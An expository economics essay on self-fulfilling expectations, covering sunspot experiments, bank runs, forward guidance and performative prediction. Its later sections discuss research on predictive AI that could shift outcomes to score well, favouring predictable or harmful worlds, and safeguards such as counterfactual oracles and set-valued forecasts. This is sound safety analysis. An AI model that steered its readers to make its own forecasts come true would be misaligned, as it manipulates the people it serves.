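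Moving down was also easier than moving up. If five of the six firms hire 16 workers, each of the five earns 8 and the other firm earns 6.875. If only four do, they earn 4.4 each, while the other two still earn 6.875. Two pessimistic firms are therefore enough to make hiring 16 workers the less profitable choice, even if the average forecast is high.

### Following a signal without training

All these experiments trained people to believe in the signal. Fehr and colleagues left the training out. They recruited 288 students at the Technical University of Berlin and put them in groups of six for 80 periods. In each period, the computer paired people at random within their group, and both picked a number from 0 to 100. Each person earned

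200 − (difference between the two numbers)²/50

points. The experimenters paid out ten randomly chosen periods at one cent per point, and participants earned about 21 euros on average, including 3 euros for showing up.

Any number was an equilibrium if both people picked it, and every equilibrium gave them the same number of points. But 50 was the safest choice, because it guaranteed at least 150 points whatever the other person did. Without a signal, all six groups settled on 50, typically within three periods.

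When both people saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, all six groups learned to choose the number it showed. They did so even though they had passed a quiz showing that the signal could not affect their pay. Sunspot equilibria can therefore emerge without training if the signal is public and obviously corresponds to a choice.

The students sometimes followed private signals too, although doing so is not an equilibrium. Suppose each person sees a separate signal, and the two signals agree 90.5% of the time. If everyone picks the number on their own signal, someone who sees 100 should pick 90.5, the choice she expects from her partner on average. If everyone does that, the best choice is about 83, and repeating this reasoning leads to 50. Three of the six groups settled on 50. Two settled on 10 or 90, depending on the signal, as if they had taken only the first step, and one never settled.

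The mistake survived because picking 100 instead of 90.5 cost an average of only 1.8 points out of 200, less than two cents. When the signals agreed only 62.5% of the time, the same mistake cost 28 points, and all six groups learned to pick 50. Fehr and colleagues suggest that some people judged the extra reasoning not worth the effort. Theories that allow only exact equilibria would not account for behaviour like this, which can last as long as the losses stay small.

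Private signals also weakened the effect of public ones. Twelve groups saw a public signal as well as private signals that agreed 62.5% of the time. In equilibrium they should have ignored the private signals, but only five groups fully followed the public one. Two compromised on 25 and 75, one chose 50, and four never settled. People outside the laboratory always have other sources of information, so a public announcement probably affects them less than it would if it were the only signal.

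A random signal can also leave everyone worse off. In *Discoordination and Miscoordination Caused by Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Siebert and Yang, 2017), fixed groups of three repeatedly played a stag hunt. A signal pointed at random to the joint hunt or to the safer choice, and it led some players to choose differently from the rest of their group. Arifovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Julie Beugnot and others in which participants reached the best equilibrium without a signal. With a signal, they often failed to reach it, and they did not coordinate on the signal either.

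Most of these experiments used signals, like the coin outside the bank, to select between equilibria that could occur without them. Economists have more often tried to explain business cycles with sunspots around a single indeterminate steady state, where the results of learning theory are most contested. Only the experiment by Marimon and colleagues comes close to that case, and its evidence is the weakest because the cycle needed a real shock to start and then faded.

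### Is a group of six an economy?

Duffy (2016), in *Macroeconomics*, argues that an experiment does not need many people to test a macroeconomic model, because small groups can already produce nearly competitive outcomes. This is less reassuring for coordination games than for ordinary markets. To test whether group size affects coordination, economists linked two laboratories and had more than 1,200 people play a repeated bank-run game in groups of between 10 and more than 80. Standard theories of equilibrium selection predicted that group size would make no difference. But when waiting was risky enough, the larger groups always ended in a run and never followed public announcements, while groups of ten sometimes avoided a run.

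Chance may be part of the reason. Suppose that waiting pays only if at least 70% of depositors wait, and that each person independently waits with a probability of 60%. A group of ten then reaches 70% in 38% of attempts and may conclude that waiting is safe. A group of 80 reaches it in only about 4% of attempts. If this is right, experiments with small groups make coordination on the better equilibrium look easier than it would be at a bank with thousands of depositors.

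The sessions are also short. Fifty or eighty periods can show which equilibrium people reach first but not how long they stay there, since the escapes described in the last section could take thousands of periods. Participants also risk only a few dollars, whereas a depositor may lose her savings.

The experimenter also chooses the signal everyone sees, its wording and, in most cases, how well it predicted outcomes during practice. These experiments show that people can follow a sunspot once they are paying attention to it, but not how a population would come to notice the same meaningless signal without an experimenter's help, which is the harder thing to explain outside the laboratory.

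### Language models as participants

Large groups and long sessions are expensive, and some economists have tried replacing people with language models. In 2025 Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Hommes put language models into the forecasting experiments described above. Each model's forecast affected the price, and the models saw that price before forecasting again. If the models could see the last three periods and their answers were allowed to vary widely, they reproduced the main result from experiments with people, that prices behave differently depending on whether high forecasts lower or raise them. Like people, the models did not have rational expectations, but their forecasts varied less than people's.

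This kind of match could come partly from memory, since the models' training data may have included accounts of the original experiments. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, avoided this problem by inventing 883,320 new games and having 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of them. They had already built their simulated players with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, using instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning. They had chosen the mixture of instructions that best matched human choices in an older game, then checked it on variants of that game.

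On average, the simulated players gave the choices people actually made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.38 times as much as the game's equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning did. The instructions had to describe reasons for behaving a certain way. Manning and Horton point out that a model told to offer between 6 and 9 dollars could match people's offers perfectly when they divide 20 dollars, but the same instruction would make no sense when they divide 5.

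These tests measured how people play a game the first time. Predicting those first choices accurately is not enough to predict which equilibrium a group reaches, because that also depends on what members do after seeing one another's choices. In the share market, small differences in how people react to recent prices determine whether prices swing slowly or form a bubble.

Shared training data could cause a more serious problem in games with several equilibria. People who must pick the same number from 0 to 100 have to guess which number a stranger would find obvious. Copies of one language model may pick the same number simply because they are copies, and so coordinate immediately where people would struggle.

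Too little variety among simulated depositors can also change the equilibria, even when the simulation matches the average depositor exactly. The bank in the running example has equilibria at 10%, 40% and 90% because its depositors' critical values differ. If every simulated depositor withdrew as soon as she expected 40% to withdraw, the reaction map would be a single step, and the only self-confirming predictions would be 0% and 100%.

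## Can a central bank choose the equilibrium by announcing it?

Laboratory participants often followed announcements they knew to be random. A central bank has far more authority than a random signal, and it may want to use that authority to steer people towards the better of two equilibria.

At the bank in the running example, a first forecast of 30% withdrawals eventually leads to withdrawals of 10%, while a first forecast of 50% eventually leads to withdrawals of 90%. Both forecasts are wrong, but they put expectations in the basins of attraction of different equilibria.

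The announcement works only if people believe it, though partial belief may be enough. If a rumour has led depositors to expect 50% of them to withdraw, and the authorities publish a forecast of 10%, depositors who average the two numbers must give the official one a weight of just over 25% for their expectation to fall below 40%. Once a run is under way and they expect 90%, the weight has to exceed 62.5%. If they give the forecast a weight of only 50%, they expect 50% to withdraw, 51.6% do, and the forecast looks badly wrong the same day. Depositors will probably give the next one less weight.

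### Forecasts and promises

Central banks often announce where they expect to set interest rates, a practice called forward guidance. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish two kinds. With "Delphic" guidance, the central bank forecasts the economy and its likely policy without committing to anything. With "Odyssean" guidance, it commits itself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

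The same announcement can be read as a forecast or as a promise. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". As a forecast, this meant that the Fed expected a weak economy for almost three more years, which was a reason to spend less, but as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery, it was a reason to spend more.

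People seem to have treated earlier Fed announcements largely as forecasts. Between 1994 and 2007, when an announcement led markets to expect higher interest rates, professional forecasters lowered their forecasts of unemployment and raised those of inflation, even though tighter policy should raise unemployment and lower inflation. Campbell and colleagues conclude that forecasters thought the Fed knew something good about the economy that they did not.

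Promises are harder to make believable because the central bank will later want to break them. A promise of low rates helps by raising spending now, but once spending has risen, keeping the promise only brings unwanted inflation. The Fed's rate-setting committee usually meets eight times a year and could vote to end the policy at any meeting.

### When do words add anything to a rule?

In *Forward Guidance*, Bassetto (2019) asks whether a central bank gains anything by announcing such promises. In his model, the bank sends a message, the public forms its expectations, and the bank then sets inflation. The message doesn't restrict what the bank can do, so it is what game theorists call cheap talk.

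In one example, the bank wants 2% inflation but also wants output 1% higher than normal, which it can achieve by surprising the public with slightly more inflation. If the public expects the bank to give in to this temptation every time, inflation is over 40% and output is no higher. In a better equilibrium, the bank announces 2% and delivers it, because a single broken promise would make the public expect more than 40% forever. The same outcome is possible without any announcement if the public expects 2% and punishes any other inflation rate in the same way.

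Bassetto proves that if the bank knows nothing that the public doesn't, it can achieve equally good equilibrium outcomes with or without messages. Duarte (2019), in *Comment on "Forward guidance"*, reports that adding a lower bound on interest rates does not change the main conclusions.

Announcements help when the bank has private information, especially about its own aims. In another of Bassetto's examples, the bank's inflation target is 1.5%, 1.75% or 2.5%, and only the bank knows which. If it cares enough about its future reputation, it can truthfully announce the exact target. If it cares a little less, it can only announce either 2.5% or "one of the lower two", because the public would not believe anything more precise. If it cares even less, it cannot say anything useful.

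The theorem concerns which outcomes are possible, and Bassetto says he does not model how people settle on one of them. The forecaster at the bank changes which of the three self-confirming predictions comes true but does not add a fourth. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, so an announcement can select an equilibrium only if people have already coordinated on listening to it.

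### A promise of low interest rates

Forward guidance matters most when the interest rate is already at its floor. The central bank can't cut the rate further, but it can promise to keep it low after the economy has recovered. If people expect a boom and higher inflation then, they have reason to spend now. Paul Krugman made this argument in the 1990s, and Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford developed it in 2003.

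In the New Keynesian model, the promise has too large an effect. Suppose s = 1, d = 0.99 and k = 0.3, as in the third section, and the bank promises to cut the quarterly interest rate by 0.1 points for one future quarter, keeping it unchanged until then. During the cut, output is 0.1 points higher and inflation 0.03 points higher. One quarter earlier, people expect both. They spend 0.1 points more because they expect to be better off, and another 0.03 because higher expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, so output is 0.13 points higher. This raises inflation in that quarter too, which raises spending in the quarter before it, and so on back to the day of the promise.

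The further ahead a central bank promises a rate cut, the more the promise raises output today. A cut promised for a year from now raises output by 0.55 points, and one promised for two years from now raises it by 4.7 points, 47 times as much as the same cut made today. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson called this implausible result the forward guidance puzzle. Even if prices never changed, a cut promised for twenty years from now would have as much effect as a cut today.

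Some fixes to the model make people respond less to the distant future. Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson showed in 2016 that households who cannot insure against losing income or borrow freely react less to future interest rates because they want to keep their savings. Angeletos and Lian argued in 2018 that a person who heard the promise may doubt that everyone else heard it and will act on it, which weakens each step in the chain of expectations. Changing only how households behave may not be enough. If they give next quarter's spending a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, the effect in the example still eventually grows by about 59% for each quarter of delay, down from 71%, because firms' prices still feed back into the real interest rate.

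The evidence does not show that promises are weak. D'Amico and King (2015) estimated that anticipated policy has larger effects than unanticipated policy, and that the effects of anticipated policy grow as the guidance reaches further ahead. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, found that the Fed would have done better to follow a simple rule in the first years after the crisis, but that its promises appear to have raised output from late 2011. Both results depend on separating promises from forecasts, and neither implies anything like a 47-fold effect.

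### The assumption about what happens afterwards

In a 2017 article on the liquidity trap, Cochrane traced the puzzle to equilibrium selection. The calculation above assumes that output and inflation are exactly at their normal levels once the promised cut is over, but the interest-rate path does not imply this. If the bank simply holds the rate at its normal level afterwards, inflation could also be 0.03 points below target and output 0.04 points below normal in the first quarter, with both gaps then shrinking by 42% a quarter. People's forecasts would be correct in this case too.

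| When the 0.1-point cut happens | Output today if the economy is normal after the cut | Output today in the other equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Now | +0.1 | +0.04 |
| In one year | +0.55 | +0.004 |
| In two years | +4.7 | +0.0005 |

Both columns have the same interest rates. They differ only in the inflation and output assumed after the cut, and by too little to measure in real data. Cochrane prefers equilibria like the one on the right, in which promises about the distant future have little effect today.

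Defenders of the standard choice can reply that the bank will follow the Taylor principle after the cut, which leaves only one bounded equilibrium. But then the public has to believe that the bank will follow that rule as well as keep rates low. Announcing only a path for interest rates is therefore not enough to pick an equilibrium.

### "Whatever it takes"

The euro crisis provides the leading example of an announcement that may have removed a bad equilibrium. By July 2012 the Spanish government was paying over 7% to borrow for ten years. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told investors in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB set out a new programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, which it has never used. Under it, the ECB could buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with up to three years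 left to run, provided the country accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme.

In an invented example, a government must borrow 100 and repay it in a year. It can repay up to 130 in a good year and up to 108 in a bad one, which has a 20% chance. If it defaults, lenders recover 60. They can earn 3% safely elsewhere. If lenders expect no default, they accept 3%, and the government owes 103, which it can repay even in a bad year. If they expect a default in a bad year, they demand 13.75% so that they still earn 3% on average. The government then owes 113.75 and defaults in a bad year.

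Now suppose a central bank offers to lend any amount at 5%. The government never has to repay more than 105, so it never defaults. Private lenders know this and accept 3%, so the central bank lends nothing. As with deposit insurance in the Diamond–Dybvig model, the offer removes the bad equilibrium at no cost.

The outcome is different if the government can repay only 100 in a bad year, because it will then default in that year even at 3%. Private lenders will not lend at 5%, so the central bank has to make the loan itself and loses 7 on average compared with a safe investment. The same offer is now a transfer from the central bank's owners to the government, or to those who already hold its bonds.

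In 2014 Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated that the ECB's announcements lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and left German and French yields unchanged. Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found that yields fell most in the countries where they had risen most, even though government debt kept growing relative to output. They took this as evidence that fear, not debt, had driven the crisis.

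Both findings are also consistent with investors having concluded that richer countries would share the losses. Such a guarantee is worth most to the governments most likely to default, and it raises bond prices even when nobody uses it. The ECB had agreed to be treated like any other creditor in a default, so it could have lost money. Critics in Germany argued that it was exceeding its powers, though the EU's Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2015. Fundamentals were also changing. In June 2012 euro-area leaders had agreed to create a common bank supervisor, and their permanent rescue fund opened in October.

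The speed of the change favours the first account, since yields began to fall within hours of a speech that announced no new law or money. But the speech also revealed what the ECB was willing to risk. From the data we can conclude only that the promise mattered a great deal, not how much of its value came from coordination and how much from insurance. Under its earlier programme, the ECB spent more than 200 billion euros on bonds without ending the crisis, which suggests that the absence of a limit mattered more than the purchases.

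### Can people listen too closely?

An announcement coordinates people because each knows the others have heard it. Morris and Shin pointed out in 2002 that this shared knowledge also makes people rely on the announcement too much.

Suppose people are estimating something, such as the strength of demand, and care three times as much about being close to one another's estimates as about being right. Each has a private estimate with a typical error of 1, and all see an official estimate with a typical error of 2. The most accurate combination gives the official estimate a weight of 20%. In equilibrium people give it 50%, because it is also their best guide to what others will think. Their average squared error is then 1.25, compared with 1 if there were no official estimate and 0.8 if they gave it a weight of 20%.

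In 2006 Lars Svensson, who later joined the board of Sweden's central bank, replied that the result supports openness. Making an official estimate slightly more precise can do harm only if its squared error is more than eight times that of private estimates. In the example, publishing is better than silence if the official number's typical error is below about 1.4. If the official number is at least as accurate as the private ones, publishing is always better, however strong the desire to conform. Svensson thought central banks would normally meet this standard. He seems right about economic forecasts, but it is less clear for subjects on which a central bank has no special knowledge, such as the proper price of shares.

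In *Forward Guidance and Financial Conditions*, Caballero and Simsek (2026) find that guidance has a drawback even if the central bank's message is accurate. Guidance makes policy more predictable, so traders take more risk to correct mispriced assets. But it also moves share prices and long-term interest rates on the day of the announcement, when the economy may not need them to move, and the bank adjusts its rate too gradually to offset this fully. They conclude that a central bank should give more guidance when markets are noisy, and should describe the overall financial conditions it wants instead of its interest rate.

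### Announcements to people who learn

Models with rational expectations assume that people already understand the policy, so these models can't show what explaining it achieves. Eusepi and Preston therefore study communication with people who learn from data. These people have no past data on an unprecedented promise, so they react to it much less, and guidance at the lower bound is far less effective than under rational expectations.

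Eusepi and Preston (2010) found that without communication, a rule that satisfies the Taylor principle may not keep the economy stable, because people's forecasts of interest rates can drift away from what the bank will do. The bank can restore stability by explaining its rule, or by naming the variables it responds to, since people can then estimate the rest. Announcing only the inflation target does not restore stability if shocks are persistent. For people who learn, then, the useful announcement describes how the bank reacts to events, and its effect lasts because later data keep confirming it.

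This may not require formal promises. Campbell and colleagues (2012) found that between 1996 and 2007, the interest rate that markets expected a year ahead typically differed by only 0.09 percentage points from what a simple rule implied.

### What central banks announced in 2025 and 2026

Caballero and Simsek cite a count by Briggs and others, in which about half of the major central banks gave forward guidance in the early 2000s and almost all did by the late 2010s. Only four episodes involved an explicit commitment to a path for interest rates, so central banks have rarely tried Odyssean guidance.

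In 2025 the ECB repeatedly said that it was "not pre-committing to a particular rate path" and would decide meeting by meeting. But it kept a bond-buying instrument from 2022 available against disorderly markets, so it still relied on a conditional promise like the one it made in 2012. The Bank of England called its approach to cutting rates gradual and careful, with no preset path. The Bank of Japan said it would keep raising rates if its economic outlook came true, which is Delphic guidance.

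The Federal Reserve went further under Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), its June statement dropped forward guidance, and Warsh did not submit an interest-rate projection. He argued that market prices are probably a central banker's most important source of information, but are useless if they only reflect what the Fed has said, which is close to Morris and Shin's worry. His colleagues still submitted projections, and a reporter pointed out that markets were treating those as guidance.

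Warsh did make one unconditional announcement, that the committee "will deliver price stability". He kept a promise about where inflation will end up but dropped the description of how the Fed will get there, which Eusepi and Preston's learners need most. After the October meeting, Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* quoted an investment manager who called the refusal to give guidance potentially self-defeating, because short-term market rates had fallen while the Fed was counting on markets to restrain spending. The Fed's communications task force is due to propose changes, which may include changes to the projections themselves.

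## Who chooses when a predictor has several self-confirming answers?

Central bankers know that their forecasts change what people do, and they can publish the one that leads to a better outcome. Machine-learning forecasts of which road will be fastest or which borrowers will default also change what people do, but designers usually train the models only to be accurate. If several forecasts would each come true, accuracy may not determine which one the model gives.

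### Retraining a model on its own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard form in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to an applicant whom its model rates as likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Using the model changes the data that the bank will later use to judge it.

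Let D(θ) be the data that people generate once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller average error on D(θ), so retraining on that data gives the same model. In the bank example, a model that publishes a single number p leads a share g(p) of depositors to withdraw. The number with the smallest average squared error on the resulting data is g(p), so the model is stable exactly when p = g(p). The stable models are therefore the three self-confirming predictions, 10%, 40% and 90%.

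Organizations usually deal with shifting data by retraining again and again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the error, so when γ is large, moving away from the best model raises the error sharply. The number β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ of what it was. There can be at most one stable model, because retraining leaves stable models unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer together.

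With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires a sensitivity below 1. At the bank, the sensitivity is the steepest slope of g, which is 1.16 at a forecast of about 47%. The condition therefore fails, as it must when there are three stable models. Retraining is the repeated correction described in the first section, and it ends at 10% or 90% depending on the first forecast.

Beyond the threshold, retraining may also never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts a half or more and 1 otherwise, like the electorate that deserts any candidate who is forecast to win. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The forecasts for the two roads, where the sensitivity is exactly 1, never settle either. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami,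 2024) shows that retraining converges in a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. The radio station that averaged all past traffic shares is a simple example of this approach, but using old data does not remove extra stable points.

### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

Suppose a model publishes p as the chance that a depositor withdraws. Its designers pick a depositor at random and record 1 if she withdrew and 0 if she didn't. The model's error is the squared difference between this number and p. If p is self-confirming, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 40% and 0.09 at 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts are therefore equally accurate, although the bank survives at 10% and fails at 90%.

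The tie depends on the numbers chosen. If the run equilibrium were at 95%, its expected error would be 0.0475, and forecasting a run would score better than forecasting calm.

The tie also holds only among self-confirming forecasts, and some forecasts that don't come true have a lower expected error than all three. If the model announces 0%, 3.6% of depositors withdraw and the expected error is 0.036. If it announces 100%, 94.6% withdraw and the expected error is 0.054. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it causes. At this bank the optimal forecast is 0%, even though it doesn't come true.

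The expected error has two parts:

g(p)(1 − g(p)) + (g(p) − p)².

The model's average squared error has two parts. The first measures how hard it is to predict a depositor's decision, and the second comes from the forecast's own mistake. If the model lowers its forecast from 10% to 9%, 9.25% of depositors withdraw. The forecast is then off by a quarter of a percentage point, which adds only 0.000006 to the error, while the first part falls from 0.09 to 0.084. The model therefore reduces its error by making depositors more predictable.

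Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that an honest forecast gets the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a case in which forecasts influence the outcome only weakly and only one forecast would come true, yet a different forecast scores better. They also prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming.

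With squared error and two outcomes, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is off by its distance from 50% times the slope of g at that forecast. If the slope is 0.2, a best-scoring forecast of 90% is 8 percentage points too high. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated about a thousand random worlds with five outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecasts were typically off by the equivalent of moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

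In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The self-confirming answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the best-scoring answer for their formula is a 100% chance of a run. Readers then cause a run with a probability of 94.6%, so the expected error is 0.054. No answer near the low end of the range has an expected error below about 0.078.

### Can a better score solve the problem?

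If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to self-confirming as one likes. But they prove that every rule with this guarantee has extremely uneven stakes. The rule might reward accuracy with millions of dollars when the true probability is near two thirds, but with only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can offer the guarantee.

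Even with two outcomes, the tailored rule favours either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast. The rule in the proof favours the forecast that gives the highest probability to the outcome the designer lists first. At the bank, listing "withdraws" before "stays" would make forecasting a run the best answer, so the designer would be choosing the equilibrium, perhaps without noticing.

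Another approach is to grade each forecast against outcomes that the training procedure treats as given, so that the model is not rewarded for changing them. Retraining works this way. It can stop only at a self-confirming forecast, and the starting point determines which one. Oesterheld and colleagues think such models could be safer, because they report accurately and do not choose among self-confirming forecasts to serve a goal.

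### Could predictors favour predictable worlds?

A capable model that works out how people will react to its answers is a greater worry. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as predictors of the world. A model trained on historical text has never influenced that text, so its training does not show whether it should allow for its own influence when it predicts the future. It might ignore that influence, or it might look for an answer that will come true once people have read it.

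A predictor that looks for the most accurate self-confirming answer will tend to pick outcomes that are stable and easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such outcomes are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They argue that even the apparently harmless aim of maximizing accuracy could be dangerous, but they do not assume that models will in fact have it.

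People may bring about a future they dislike. If a trusted model predicts that share prices will fall, each investor does better by selling first, even though everyone would prefer that nobody sold. Depositors who hear a forecast of 90% face the same choice. Even if people refused to act on forecasts of disaster, the model would do best with futures that are predictable and look good to its readers, whether or not they are good.

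These are arguments about what a model could do, not observations of one doing it. Oesterheld and colleagues' results support the part about incentives, since they show that a perfect forecaster graded on accuracy usually gains by shifting the outcome. Their theorems do not address whether training produces a model that acts on that incentive.

A direct remedy would be to tell the model which outcomes people want. Some forecasts are already meant to bring about better outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. A prediction that a student will not graduate may then be a success if it turns out to be wrong. But Hubinger and colleagues note that a model rewarded for bringing about good outcomes is effectively an agent,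 which people who build pure predictors for safety want to avoid.

### Predicting as if nobody read the answer

Researchers have proposed "counterfactual oracles", which predict what would happen if nobody saw their answers. In the version that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, people commit in advance to letting a random draw decide whether they read the answer, and they ask the model what will happen if they don't read it. If only unread answers count towards the model's score, the model cannot improve its score by influencing readers.

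However, the answer may be wrong as soon as someone reads it. Suppose 50% of the bank's depositors would withdraw if there were no forecast. The oracle predicts 50%, the bank publishes the prediction, and 51.6% withdraw. This error is small, but in the two-road example a forecast that did not account for its effect on readers could be wrong by most of the traffic. Publishing the answer can also help cause a run, even though the model gains nothing from it.

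Hubinger and colleagues also warn that if a random draw hid the model's answer, the model might conclude that something had tampered with the draw. The answer could also affect the world without anyone seeing it directly, if other predictors were forecasting it and people read their forecasts. They think the model would probably have to predict a world without any powerful AI systems, and are generally pessimistic about the approach. Asking only about the past prevents the answer from causally affecting its own outcome, but it doesn't help a depositor who wants to know what will happen tomorrow.

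### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes what would happen if no one read it, which its readers know is not the case. In a recent single-author preprint, he proposes that the predictor report a set of values, using a rule that leaves it no choice.

Let f(C) be the outcome if the predictor announces the set C. If C contains a single number p, the outcome is g(p). If C is empty, f(C) is the outcome when the predictor gives no information. Requiring only that the outcome lie in the announced set is too weak. A forecast of "between 0% and 100%" always passes, and 10% alone and 90% alone pass too, so someone would still have to choose among them.

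Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter requirement. A reader who hears a set of values may narrow it down to a smaller set and act on that. The answer should contain the outcome of every such narrowing and nothing else. In symbols, he defines the operator

F(C) = all the outcomes f(C′), where C′ is any subset of C,

and requires that F(C) = C.

A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C can only enlarge F(C) or leave it unchanged. The possible answers also form a complete lattice, meaning that for any collection of these sets there is a largest set contained in all of them and a smallest set that contains them all. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a map with these properties always has a least fixed point, which is contained in every other fixed point. Heitzig's predictor reports that set. Knaster–Tarski therefore picks out a particular answer, whereas Brouwer's theorem guarantees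 only that some fixed point exists. If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, the reported set contains a single number.

One can build the answer up from the empty set, which produces the baseline. The baseline produces a new outcome, and each new set produces more outcomes until nothing is added, possibly only in the limit. The result may be a set of separate points, so Heitzig also considers predictors that report only intervals. For these, he proves that the answer is easy to calculate if the map g is continuous and never decreases, as in the bank example, and if there is no "overshoot". No overshoot means that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside the range of outcomes that its individual values would produce.

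Under these conditions, the answer is the range between the baseline and the self-confirming value that repeated correction reaches from that baseline. If 30% of the bank's depositors would withdraw without a forecast, repeated correction leads to 10%, so the answer is "between 10% and 30%". This range passes the test because single forecasts within it produce withdrawals of 10% to 28.8%, and 30% withdraw without a forecast. If the baseline is 50%, the answer is "between 50% and 90%".

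Reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest stable value would not work. With a baseline of 45%, the nearest stable value is 10%, but repeated correction leads to 90%.

The no-overshoot condition depends on how people react to vagueness, and it could easily fail. Depositors who hear "between 10% and 30%" might be alarmed that the forecaster doesn't know, and 45% of them might withdraw. Heitzig's own worked example violates the condition. A founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and the self-confirming answers are 10%, 80% and 90%. Ambiguity pulls the outcome towards a baseline of 40%. If answers don't have to be intervals, the least answer is everything from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%, which excludes both 80% and 90%.

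Heitzig offers a wider variant for people who want to treat every self-confirming value alike. It is the smallest set that passes the test and contains the baseline and all the self-confirming values. For the founder, this is the range from 10% to 90%. Under the no-overshoot condition, the bank gets the same range whether the baseline is 30% or 50%. That range is correct, but we learn little more from it than that a run is possible.

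A range can still be useful for deciding whether to act. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could use the upper end of a range of probabilities of harm to decide whether to allow an action, refuse it or refer it to someone else. If the bank's managers needed to be sure that fewer than 20% of depositors would withdraw, a forecast of "between 10% and 30%" would give them reason to be careful, whereas a single self-confirming forecast of 10% would not.

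The rule settles which answer to give, but the predictor still has to estimate how people would react to announcements that nobody will ever make, and data exist only for the announcement actually made. Heitzig lists this as an open question. It matters most near the boundary between two basins of attraction. At the bank, an estimated baseline of 39% gives "between 10% and 39%", while an estimate of 41% gives "between 41% and 90%", so an error of two points, or a slight bias, would be enough to change the answer from calm to a run. Heitzig would reduce the risk of bias by training one network only to predict reactions accurately and leaving the search for the fixed point to a separate procedure. Training would then not reward the network for steering the search, but the estimate of the baseline would be no more accurate.

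## Can all the equilibria of a model be found?

Heitzig's wider forecast has to cover every self-confirming value, which means finding them all first. This is easy in the bank example, because the formula shows them. For most models, economists have only a set of equations and a program that solves them, and the program normally returns a single equilibrium.

### Why programs return one equilibrium

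Most programs start from a guess and improve it until the equations hold closely enough. The equilibrium they reach depends on the guess and the method. In the bank example, repeated correction reaches 10% or 90%, depending on the starting guess, and finds 40% only if it starts there. Newton's method draws the tangent to the curve g(p) − p at the current guess and moves to the point where the tangent reaches zero. In one step it goes from 25% to 90%, from 50% to 40%, and from 65% to 10%, which is not how any depositor behaves.

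Economists also solve large models with neural networks, which they train by reducing the average error in the model's equations. Every equilibrium has an error of zero, so the error cannot be used to choose among them. Suppose a program reduces the squared gap between g(p) and p in small steps. It ends at 10% if it starts below 23.3%, at 90% if it starts above 70%, and at 40% if it starts in between. Almost half of all starting points therefore lead to 40%, the one equilibrium that people cannot learn.

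In larger models, the form of the network matters too. Mahdi Ebrahimi Kahou, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argued in *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance* (2024) that neural networks tend towards flat solutions. This steers them away from explosive paths and can lead them to the right path when a model has several steady states. The tendency helps if the economist wants the flat solution, but it comes from the training method, not the economy.

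The error can be small even when no equilibrium is nearby. If the bad news from the first section makes an extra 1.5% of depositors withdraw regardless of what they expect, the only equilibrium is at about 93%. But a program that starts at 10% and reduces the error in small steps will stop at 23.3%, where the forecast misses the outcome by only 0.02 percentage points.

Standard macroeconomic software applies the Blanchard–Kahn count and discards explosive paths before it reports a "unique stable solution", so it has a selection rule built in. Different programs agree to about eight decimal places because, as Okano explains, they turn the model into the same matrices and apply the same filter. Their agreement is good evidence that the code is correct, but it is no evidence that the equilibrium is unique.

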